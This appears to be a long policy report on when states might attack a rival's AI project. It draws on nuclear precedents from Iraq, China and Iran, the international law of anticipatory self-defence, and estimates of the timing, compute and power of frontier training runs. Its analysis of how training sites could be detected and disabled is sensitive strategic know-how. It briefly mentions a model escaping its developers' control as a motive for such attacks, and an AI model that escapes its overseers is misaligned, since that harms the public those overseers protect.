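Inspectors were already gathering better evidence before the invasion of Iraq. They had returned to the country in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The agency wanted more time, but the invasion began on 20 March. American investigators then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not tried to restart it.

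Few cases fit the argument for waiting as well as the invasion of Iraq. Even a real programme was unlikely to finish within a few more months, and the inspections already under way were a good test. Keeping the invasion force in place would have been expensive, but far less so than a long war. Iraq did have difficulty proving its innocence, which is how Debs and Monteiro explain the decision to invade, but that difficulty was shrinking by the week when the war began.

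### China's programme, which the United States left alone

In the early 1960s American officials knew that China was working on a bomb and expected it to succeed within a few years. Fuhrmann writes that President Kennedy was deeply worried and that his government considered options including sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using small nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

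The deadline for attacking China's nuclear programme was its first test, and American analysts misjudged when that would come. In August 1964 they could see that a test site was almost ready, but they expected no test before the end of the year because they thought China lacked the plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. If President Johnson had planned to attack at the last possible moment, he would have been too late.

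Before China's first nuclear test, President Johnson had decided not to attack its nuclear programme. In September 1964 his senior advisers agreed that they would rather see a Chinese test than start an unprovoked war to prevent one. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, that China would probably be cautious with it, and that bombing would only delay the programme.

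China did turn out to be cautious. It kept a small arsenal for decades, and an American president visited Beijing in 1972. Kennedy seems to have overestimated the loss (L), and a government might make the same mistake about an AI project whose capabilities it can only imagine. The good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right, since it could have been luck, but it does show that a government can let a rival pass a feared threshold and recover by other means.

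### Iran and the zone of immunity

Israel's dispute with Iran produced the clearest statement of a deadline set by the attacker's own abilities. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned in late 2011 that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity", in which enough of its programme would be underground or dispersed for an attack to achieve little, whether or not Iran had decided to build a bomb. He thought less than a year remained. His main worry was Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain.

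In the earlier calculation, this is a forecast that the chance of success (s) is about to collapse. A government that accepts such a forecast will attack on weaker evidence. But the forecast applied only to Israel. The United States had bombs that could reach deeper, so its deadline was later and it urged Israel to wait.

Barak's deadline passed without an attack. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal with the United States and other powers that limited its enrichment, and the limits held for a few years. President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. When Israel attacked in June 2025, it still could not destroy the deepest sites. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, infers that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu meant to draw the United States into striking those sites. American aircraft bombed Fordow about thirteen years after Barak had expected the opportunity to close.

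The warning had some merit. In 2011 Iran had no uranium enriched to 60%, a level close to weapons grade, and by 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms. An early attack would have faced a less advanced programme, but it would also have ruled out the deal, at least for a time.

### Breakout time

Governments also watched breakout time, meaning how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Most enrichment work goes into the early steps, when the plant must process a lot of material. By the time uranium reaches 60%, roughly 99% of the work is done.

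Under the 2015 deal, Iran's breakout time was about a year. In early 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that it had fallen to about 12 days. It stayed very short for more than two years before anyone attacked, so a short breakout time by itself did not trigger an attack.

Breakout time leaves out the work of turning enriched uranium into a bomb. Unnamed officials quoted in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* estimated that, before the June 2025 strikes, the whole process would have taken three to six months. Breakout time also measures only a government's capacity, not whether it has decided to use it. But inspectors could measure the uranium, which made estimates of breakout time fairly precise.

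### The strikes of June 2025

At the end of May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Davenport points out that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build one. Netanyahu said a bomb might be a year away or only a few months.

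Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, when American and Iranian negotiators were about to hold a sixth round of talks. A major reason for the timing was that Israeli strikes in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, making an attack less risky than it had been for years. Israeli forces bombed nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear complexes at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting and also at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed after twelve days.

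The attack also cut off a source of evidence. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they cancelled. A year later, Grossi reported in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

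### How much delay the strikes bought

Estimates of the setback ranged from months to many years. Davenport collected the estimates officials gave in the first weeks, and Ynet reported the later American one.

| Who made the estimate | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | Setback to the programme | "maybe a few months" |
| Grossi, June 2025 | Time until Iran could enrich again | Months |
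| US director of national intelligence, June 2025 | Time to rebuild the three bombed complexes | Years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Setback to Iran's ability to build a bomb | Many years |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| US intelligence, after the strikes | Time Iran would need to build a bomb | Nine months to a year |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Iran might need years to rebuild three large complexes but only months to get a small number of centrifuges running elsewhere. A state that already has uranium enriched to 60% does not need a large complex to make its first bomb. The officials also had reasons to favour particular answers. Trump had announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and his officials rejected the Defense Intelligence Agency's finding.

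The later American estimate is the most useful because analysts used the same measure before and after the strikes. They estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, so the estimate does not predict a date. It rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months, a gain of about six months. It was unchanged in May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, which implies that American analysts did not think Iran had used the time to get closer to a bomb.

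Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% limited how long the strikes could delay its nuclear programme. Iran had threatened to move the stock if attacked, and after the first Israeli strikes it told the IAEA that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. Vice President JD Vance admitted that the United States did not know whether the strikes had destroyed the stock. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms are under the rubble at Isfahan and perhaps 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in containers about the size of scuba tanks.

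Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, replied that the location hardly mattered, because Iran needs a plant to turn uranium into metal before it can make a bomb, and the strikes had destroyed that plant. His point about bottlenecks is reasonable, and the distinction between breakout time and the time to build a bomb already accounts for it. But Iran can rebuild the plant, perhaps in secret.

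The killing of scientists may have caused a delay that these estimates don't include. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters that everyone agrees "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the deaths make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

### The war of 2026 and the loss of inspections

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Since then Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed facilities. Iran agreed to procedures for the inspectors' return in September 2025 but cancelled the agreement in November. In February 2026 the agency saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26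 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked again.

The new war had little effect on the nuclear timetable. American forces concentrated on conventional weapons, the arms industry and Iran's leaders. The IAEA recorded damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, told Reuters that the uranium is probably too deep for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium, according to Ynet. There was a truce in April, but the United States was bombing Iran again by July. American analysts doubted that month that the strikes would soften Iran's terms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

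There was still no settlement in late November 2026. In CBS News' *Iran War Updates*, Trump says victory will come whenever he wants it and doubts that Iran will take the chance to make a deal. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. The agency cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or for 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels.

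Missing uranium does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. Iran denies wanting one and says it keeps inspectors out for another reason. Iranian officials quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and both the 2025 strikes and the 2026 war did follow critical IAEA findings. Iran has also argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. A government with a secret bomb project would make the same argument, so outsiders can infer little from the refusal.

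It is still unclear whether the strikes have made Iran keener on a bomb. In Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), Elizabeth Hagedorn suggests that Iran's case for building one may be growing and describes new alarm about a site called Pickaxe Mountain. Before the war, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped designing warheads in 2003. If it has resumed, outsiders may learn of it late. Historians needed years, and access to Iraqi sources after 2003, to judge how the Osirak raid had affected Iraq's nuclear programme.

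### How selective the famous cases are

Fuhrmann, writing before the attacks on Iran, counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities or materials of states without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars that had started for other reasons, which makes Osirak and al-Kibar unusual. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iran's economy. The course of the war largely determined when such attacks came, so they offer little guidance on when a government at peace should act.

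The Allies thought Norwegian heavy water was the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme, but they had to attack the supply repeatedly. The first raid failed, and a large bombing raid in 1943 set back production by only a few months. When Germany tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

In Fuhrmann's record, only the attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar came "out of the blue". Both were unusually easy targets because Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, were not about to build a bomb, and could not retaliate effectively. Fuhrmann warned that Iran would be much harder because it had many facilities, and the 2025 strikes confirmed this.

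Governments also considered many attacks that they never made. India planned to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid before calling it off at the last minute. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear programme, until a diplomatic deal froze the programme for some years. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and then gave them up.

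Advocates of early attack tend to cite Osirak and al-Kibar, while advocates of patience tend to cite China and Iraq in 2003. A fair comparison would also include Kahuta and North Korea's Yongbyon, where restraint avoided a war but did not prevent a bomb. It would also include states such as Sweden that explored a bomb and gave up without being attacked, so the fact that an attacked programme never produced a weapon is weak evidence that the attack stopped it.

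### What timing rules the cases support

The most defensible rule is that an attack sets a project back most while the project still depends on something its owner can neither move nor quickly replace. The strike on Al-Kibar is the best example. In Iran, the attackers hit large, fixed plants after the most valuable product had become small enough to carry, and they delayed the programme by months. A trained model is even easier to move. But this rule favours attacking early, when the evidence is weakest, so a government that followed it alone would risk acting on many false alarms.

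Attackers should also question their own deadlines. The deadline at Osirak had a physical basis, but the one in Iraq in 2003 came more from troop movements than from Iraqi progress. Barak's deadline applied only to a country with Israel's weapons. In China's case, analysts foresaw the deadline but got the date wrong. A government that is told "now or never" needs to ask what will become impossible, and whether an ally or a different method could still work later.

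States considering an attack should also take into account that it can end inspections, as in Iran, and leave them with worse evidence for their next decision. This loss is easy to overlook because it comes after the attack and isn't counted in estimates of damage. It matters most when the attack only delays the project, because the attacker will soon have to decide again whether to strike.

Sullivan, in his Modern War Institute essay, doubts that a nuclear programme has any natural tipping point at which attack becomes justified. Waiting for a nuclear test leaves it too late, because a failed attack could then bring nuclear retaliation. Waiting until the rival is weeks from having enough material requires almost perfect intelligence. A government that leaves a margin for error will attack earlier, and if the margin is wide enough, it will attack a peaceful programme. He thinks governments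 must still choose a point by comparing long-term costs and benefits, and must resist judging an attack by whether the bombs hit their targets.

The evidence for all these rules is thin. On the most generous reading, the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar were two successes out of two. But even if a surprise attack in peacetime had only a 22% chance of stopping a programme, two out of two would still happen about one time in twenty. The record is weaker still because Israel chose targets it expected to destroy, and later wars in Iraq and Syria obscure what the raids achieved. The war with Iran is not over, so any verdict on the strikes there is provisional.

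The cases show what can go wrong better than they show how often it does. Iraq in 2003 shows that a government can go to war over a programme that does not exist while inspectors are finding that out. Iran shows that months of bombing can leave the most important material unaccounted for. No one can use these cases to calculate the probability that an attack on an AI project would succeed, or how many months to wait. Nor did any of the attackers strike a nuclear-armed state at peace, which is the case that matters for the United States and China.

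## When international law treats an attack as too early

A government that attacks a rival's project will have to tell other states why it could not wait, and it will usually claim self-defence. International law limits how early a state can make that claim.

### The rule and its exceptions

The UN Charter, which binds nearly every state, has prohibited "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence since 1945 (Article 2(4)). The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a legal study of cyber sabotage in the AI race, lists three exceptions: consent by the affected state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence.

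Self-defence is the only realistic legal basis for attacking an American or Chinese project, because neither country would consent and both can veto a Security Council resolution. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted to restore peace. A state that relies on this right must report to the Council immediately.

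Customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, adds two conditions. Necessity means that peaceful alternatives have failed or probably would. Proportionality means using no more force than it takes to avert the attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, so spying, economic pressure and an arms build-up do not.

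### Has begun, is imminent, or is the last chance

The strictest reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence only after an armed attack has begun. After the 2026 strikes on Iran, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa said that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence, according to the Mail & Guardian. In 2019 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The obvious objection to this reading is that the first attack might decide the conflict.

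A looser test allows force against an attack that is about to happen. It comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces crossed the border and destroyed it in December 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers treat his formula as customary law. The case is an odd precedent for using force before an attack, because the rebels were already fighting.

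The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt proposed a third test in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003). He thought it absurd to make a state "take the first hit" when it could defend itself by acting earlier. Under his test, a state may strike during its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the expected attack is some way off. The adversary must be able to attack and must have irrevocably committed itself to doing so. A strike that fails any of these three conditions is preventive and unlawful.

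Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, replies in Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) that at most four states (the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel) have claimed such a right. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement. A collective declaration is an imprecise guide to each member's view, but the gap is wide enough to allow for considerable error. Heller has some sympathy with Schmitt's complaint about the first hit, but answers that states make international law by agreement, so even an absurd rule remains law until they change it.

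### Two attempts to widen imminence

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles on self-defence against armed groups abroad. Under them, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
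- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do if nobody acted;
- whether the state will have later opportunities to defend itself effectively with less harm to others.

A state need not know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, but it must have a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that one is imminent.

Three of these factors resemble terms in the earlier calculation: the probability of the danger, the size of the loss, and how much waiting reduces the chance of a successful defence. They also share its main weakness, which is that they set no minimum probability for acting when the feared loss is enormous. Critics objected that Bethlehem had presented the legal views of a few powerful states as if they were the practice of all states. He was also writing about armed groups, so applying the factors to a state extends them beyond the cases he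 addressed.

The United States had already gone further in 2002. Its National Security Strategy claimed a right to act against threats before they were fully formed, and argued that a greater threat makes a stronger case for early action, even when the time and place of the attack are uncertain. In practice, this covers preventive as well as preemptive attacks.

In 2004, a panel convened by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan argued that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take it to the Security Council. If the Council refused, there would "by definition" be time for other strategies, because the threat was not imminent. This argument is weaker for AI because it assumes that the state will get some notice when a threat becomes imminent, and because the rival may have a veto on the Council. The panel also worried that a right to strike early would belong to every state, and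 that concern is if anything stronger for AI. A legal right for the United States to bomb a Chinese training run preventively would also allow China to bomb an American one.

### The verdicts on Osirak and Iran

Israel defended its 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor as anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned it as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations", a phrase that Just Security's *Indefensible* (2025) quotes as evidence that the law is settled. But the vote does not show which test the Council members were using. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, said the United States objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, a failure that would defeat the claim under any of the tests. Israel's deadline for attacking was the reactor's start-up, which had no bearing on when Iraq might attack.

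Few states protested after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that such silence cannot create a right to destroy weapons programmes, because a new customary rule forms only when states accept it as law. Israel had not claimed such a right at the time.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 came closer to a test of the last-window argument. In a letter to the Security Council, Israel called them a last resort in "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Schmitt acknowledges in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) that the claim fails the traditional standard of imminence. Under his own test, he finds a plausible argument for each side. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so he extends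 "capability" to include the likelihood of getting one soon, particularly if the weapon would then be out of reach underground. For intent, he relies on years of Iranian threats to destroy Israel, and he thinks a state that makes such threats should bear the risk of being misunderstood. He has most difficulty with whether this was Israel's last opportunity to act, because talks were still under way.

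Heller objects that Schmitt required actual capability in 2022, when he rejected Russia's claim that it invaded Ukraine in self-defence. If it is enough that a weapon is likely in the near term, Heller asks whether that means a week or a year. A state with weaker bombs might also get the right to strike sooner, because it would lose the chance to strike effectively first. Barak's "zone of immunity" rested on such a difference.

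Adil Haque, who wrote the Just Security essay, disputes the finding on intent. He argues that an Iranian nuclear attack would be suicidal, since Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and Iran has none, and that American intelligence did not believe Iran had decided to build a bomb. Gill accepts a fairly broad definition of imminence but still requires persuasive evidence of a capability in the foreseeable future, concrete steps towards an attack, and no workable alternative. He concludes that the strikes did not meet these conditions. Middle East Eye reported that Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal".

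One prominent defence of the strikes avoids the timing tests. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany agree that preventive self-defence is unlawful. But they argue that Israel and Iran were already at war, through Iran's allies and direct exchanges of fire in 2024, so Israel was escalating a conflict and did not need a fresh justification for each attack. Haque replies that this would equally have entitled Iran to attack Israel. The argument would not help a state at peace with its rival.

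Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) raises the same objections. It points out that a hostile posture does not justify force without an actual or imminent attack, and that Iranian missiles able to reach the United States were thought to be five to ten years away.

Most legal opinion is against the strikes, but it did not prevent them. France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself in June 2025, and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution against itself. Gill suggests that states sometimes tolerate unlawful force if negotiation was practically impossible and the attacker did no more than the emergency required. A government planning to break the rule would therefore have reason to try diplomacy first and to keep the attack small.

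### A training run that has harmed no one

No court or government appears to have publicly applied these tests to a training run, so how they would apply is a matter of inference. If the test requires that an armed attack has begun, no stage of a training run meets it, because a state that trains a model on its own territory is not using force against anyone, however capable the model becomes.

Under the *Caroline* standard, the result is almost the same. Even a finished model is only a means of attack, and its owner must still decide to use it. The victim might meet the test if it had evidence that the rival would launch a disarming strike within hours of the run's completion. A forecast of the completion date is not enough. The prospect of economic subjugation is not enough either, because it involves no armed attack.

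Loss of control fits the law of self-defence even less well. If the danger is that a model escapes its developers' control, the rival has not decided to attack anyone and may be as frightened as everyone else. International law has a separate plea of necessity for a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril, but the usual view is that it cannot excuse aggression. The risk of losing control, one of the two main reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give for disabling a rival's project, therefore provides no clear legal basis for doing so by force.

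Under the Bethlehem factors, the scale of harm and the lack of later opportunities to act might favour an attack. The other factors mostly would not, unless the two states were already fighting. Much would depend on whether a fear of superintelligence counts as an objective basis for expecting an armed attack.

A state would most likely argue that it faced its last window of opportunity to stop the project. This argument suits AI projects because it doesn't require a date for the expected attack, and nobody can date the moment when a project becomes dangerous. It also fits the worry that the owner will copy the weights to other sites. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses similar language when it predicts that states will sabotage projects they perceive as imminent threats to their survival, but the law requires more than a perceived threat to justify an attack.

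Even under Schmitt's test, the state would have to prove several things, including capability. It would be claiming that the model makes an attack on it newly practical, for example by exposing its hidden missiles, so it couldn't rely on the fact that the United States and China can already attack each other with nuclear weapons. It would need evidence of what an unfinished model could do, and Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike would weaken its case.

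Intent to attack would be harder to show. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for years, and most of the lawyers cited here still did not find that enough. A large training run is not evidence of a decision to attack, because a company that wanted to sell a better chatbot would also do one.

The state would finally have to show that no peaceful option was left and that a later attack would come too late. An offer of inspections, or even a scheduled meeting, would weaken the first claim. The second is also doubtful, because attacking the rival's chips could still slow the rival after the weights had been copied. If the attack would delay the rival by only a few months, the state would be conceding that it expected another chance to attack.

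As Xu argues in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), the burden of proof lies on the state that uses force. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and therefore insufficient. Satellite images of an undeclared data centre would prove far less, and better evidence might come from spies whom the attacking government would not want to expose.

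Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be. A public threat to bomb any data centre that crosses a red line would therefore be unlawful in most of the situations that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) covers, even if nobody carried it out.

### What legal scholars and treaty drafters have proposed

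Most legal writing on AI and self-defence concerns AI as a weapon or an adviser. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, argue for letting AI systems authorise force against grave threats that are not yet imminent. They focus on who decides to use force, but their proposal would also loosen the rule on timing. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, comes closer to the problem of a training run. He criticises existing law for focusing on the start and conduct of wars and neglecting the peacetime development of military technology, when developers make choices that shape later fighting. His argument supports rules on military preparation, but it does not give anyone a right to attack a state that is preparing.

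*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would expressly allow "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes once diplomacy has failed. Any force is meant to stop when the threat is gone. States that joined would arguably have consented in advance, although a government under attack would presumably withdraw its consent. A state that never joined would not have consented, and the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. Members would therefore still need Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defence to bomb a non-member.

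### Data centres and cyber sabotage

One body of law governs whether a state may use force and another governs what it may hit, so a site's military use does not by itself give a state the right to start a war. A data centre is a civilian object unless its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A site that trains a commercial model is normally civilian. One that runs targeting software for an army may be a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, including harm from disrupting hospitals and banks that depend on the same building. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, which Just Security has analysed, made this a practical question. A training run is harder to classify if the owner intends to give the model to the armed forces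 later. Intended military use can count, but a guess that any powerful model will end up with the army is weak evidence of that intention.

The same timing tests apply to cyber sabotage only if it amounts to a use of force. States and scholars mostly judge this by effects, so an operation that wrecks machinery as a bomb would is likely to qualify. Many experts consider Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, a use of force. An operation that only interrupts a computation probably isn't one, so the attacker would not need to show that an armed attack was imminent. The operation may still violate the target's sovereignty or the ban on coercive intervention, though states disagree about how far those rules reach. The attacker also could not easily justify it as a lawful countermeasure, because countermeasures must respond to an earlier breach of international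 law, and training a model is not a breach unless the state has promised not to do it.

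## The stages of a training run and the compute and energy each uses

Whichever legal test a government relies on, it needs to estimate how far a suspected project has got. A frontier project has six stages: the developer chooses a site and builds on it, installs and tests the chips, pretrains a model, post-trains it, uses it internally and releases it. The construction figures in the table come from large American sites. A secret project elsewhere might build more slowly, or skip the first stage by taking over an existing data centre.

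| Stage | Typical duration | Share of compute | Power use | What an outsider could see | What that would fail to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting and construction | 1–2 years; up to 3.6 years to reach 1 gigawatt | None | Low | Cleared land, buildings, cooling equipment, power lines, permits | Who will use the site, and for what |
| Chip installation and testing | About 5 months from finished roof to first operation | Very little | Rises in steps, with short bursts during tests | Deliveries, cooling equipment starting up, a new electrical load | Whether the chips will train models or serve customers |
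| Pretraining | A few months, rarely worth more than about 9 | About 99% of the final run until 2024, now less | High and fairly steady | Heat and a sustained load | The model's size and progress, or whether this is pretraining at all |
| Post-training | Weeks to months, often repeated | About 1% of the final run until 2024; more than half in one reported case | High but less even | Little beyond a busy site | How much the model is improving |
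| Internal use, including automated research | Weeks or months before release, then continuing | No reliable figure | Varies with the number of AI agents at work | Perhaps leaks, or unusually fast progress | Whether the AI is doing research or routine work |
| Release | Months or years of public use | Inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 | Follows customer demand | The model itself, which outsiders can test | Any stronger model the developer has kept back |

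The stages often overlap. Developers open large sites one building at a time, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, thinks they could add newly bought chips to a run already under way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of its Astra model on 28 August 2026. It began releasing the current version six days later.

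### Building and filling the site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt (GW) of power at 1 to 3.6 years. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) reported in May that five sites of at least that size were due to come online that year, each for a different company.

Smaller sites can be built much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre with 100,000 H100s in Tennessee in 122 days, according to Musk in *Fortune* (2024). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls this speed astonishing and gives one to two years as more typical.

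Once a building has a roof, workers have to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. Epoch AI's working assumption is that this takes 150 days, or longer if cooling or power equipment is visibly missing, but xAI's whole project took less than 150 days. Engineers also have to test the chips, replace faulty ones and run short trial jobs. After that, pretraining could start on any day, but the building would look the same if the owner rented it out instead.

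### How long pretraining takes

According to a blog post by alby13 (2026), a weak source, Musk has said that pretraining a model with 10 trillion weights takes his company about two months. Epoch AI provides better evidence on the trend, finding that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 frontier models released since 2020.

That growth should stop at around nine months, because longer runs make poor use of money. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start earlier and train for longer, but it then commits itself to older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. The combined rate of improvement is

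g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year.

In a simple version of the argument, the value of a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to L × e^(−gL). The value is highest when L = 1/g, or about 8.6 months. Because the rates are uncertain, the best length could be between 6 and 14 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach the limit around 2027.

Automated research could lower the limit on training time. If methods improved tenfold a year, the same formula would give 4.6 months, so outsiders would have less warning of each run at a time when each run mattered more. The limit is also purely economic, so a state that cared more about secrecy than speed might train for longer on fewer chips.

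### A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a project needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP and has 100,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes

5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds ≈ 145 days.

If each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 130 megawatts (MW). Over 145 days, or about 3,470 hours, the run uses

130 MW × 3,470 hours ≈ 450 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

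With a million chips, the same run takes 14.5 days and draws 1,300 MW, but still uses about 450 GWh. A government that detected the run on its first day and needed 30 days to check its evidence, consult allies and decide would have almost four months left to act in the slower run, but would decide two weeks after the faster run had ended. Low-resolution satellite images, available about every three days, would show the site some 48 times during the slower run and five times during the faster one, or fewer if some days are cloudy.

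These figures depend on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) also assumes 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a lower speed for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. They assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of the chip's peak speed. At 25%, the run on 100,000 chips would take 234 days.

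Power per chip also varies. The site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic uses 1.6 kilowatts per high-end chip equivalent, based on figures in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. OpenAI's computing as a whole uses 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Across that range, the example run would use about 380 to 550 GWh.

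A site with the equivalent of a million H100s is now plausible. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that OpenAI trained Astra on roughly 100,000 of the company's newer Grace Blackwell chips and that there are plans to bring 400,000 online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Each can do about as much training work as two and a half H100s, so 400,000 would equal about a million H100s. Developers have generally used extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner, but a state that feared interruption might prefer speed.

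There are no reliable estimates of total training compute for the closed models of 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, but he won't discuss the model's internal details. An estimate would also depend on how long the run lasted. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would deliver 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 180 days.

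### The growth of post-training

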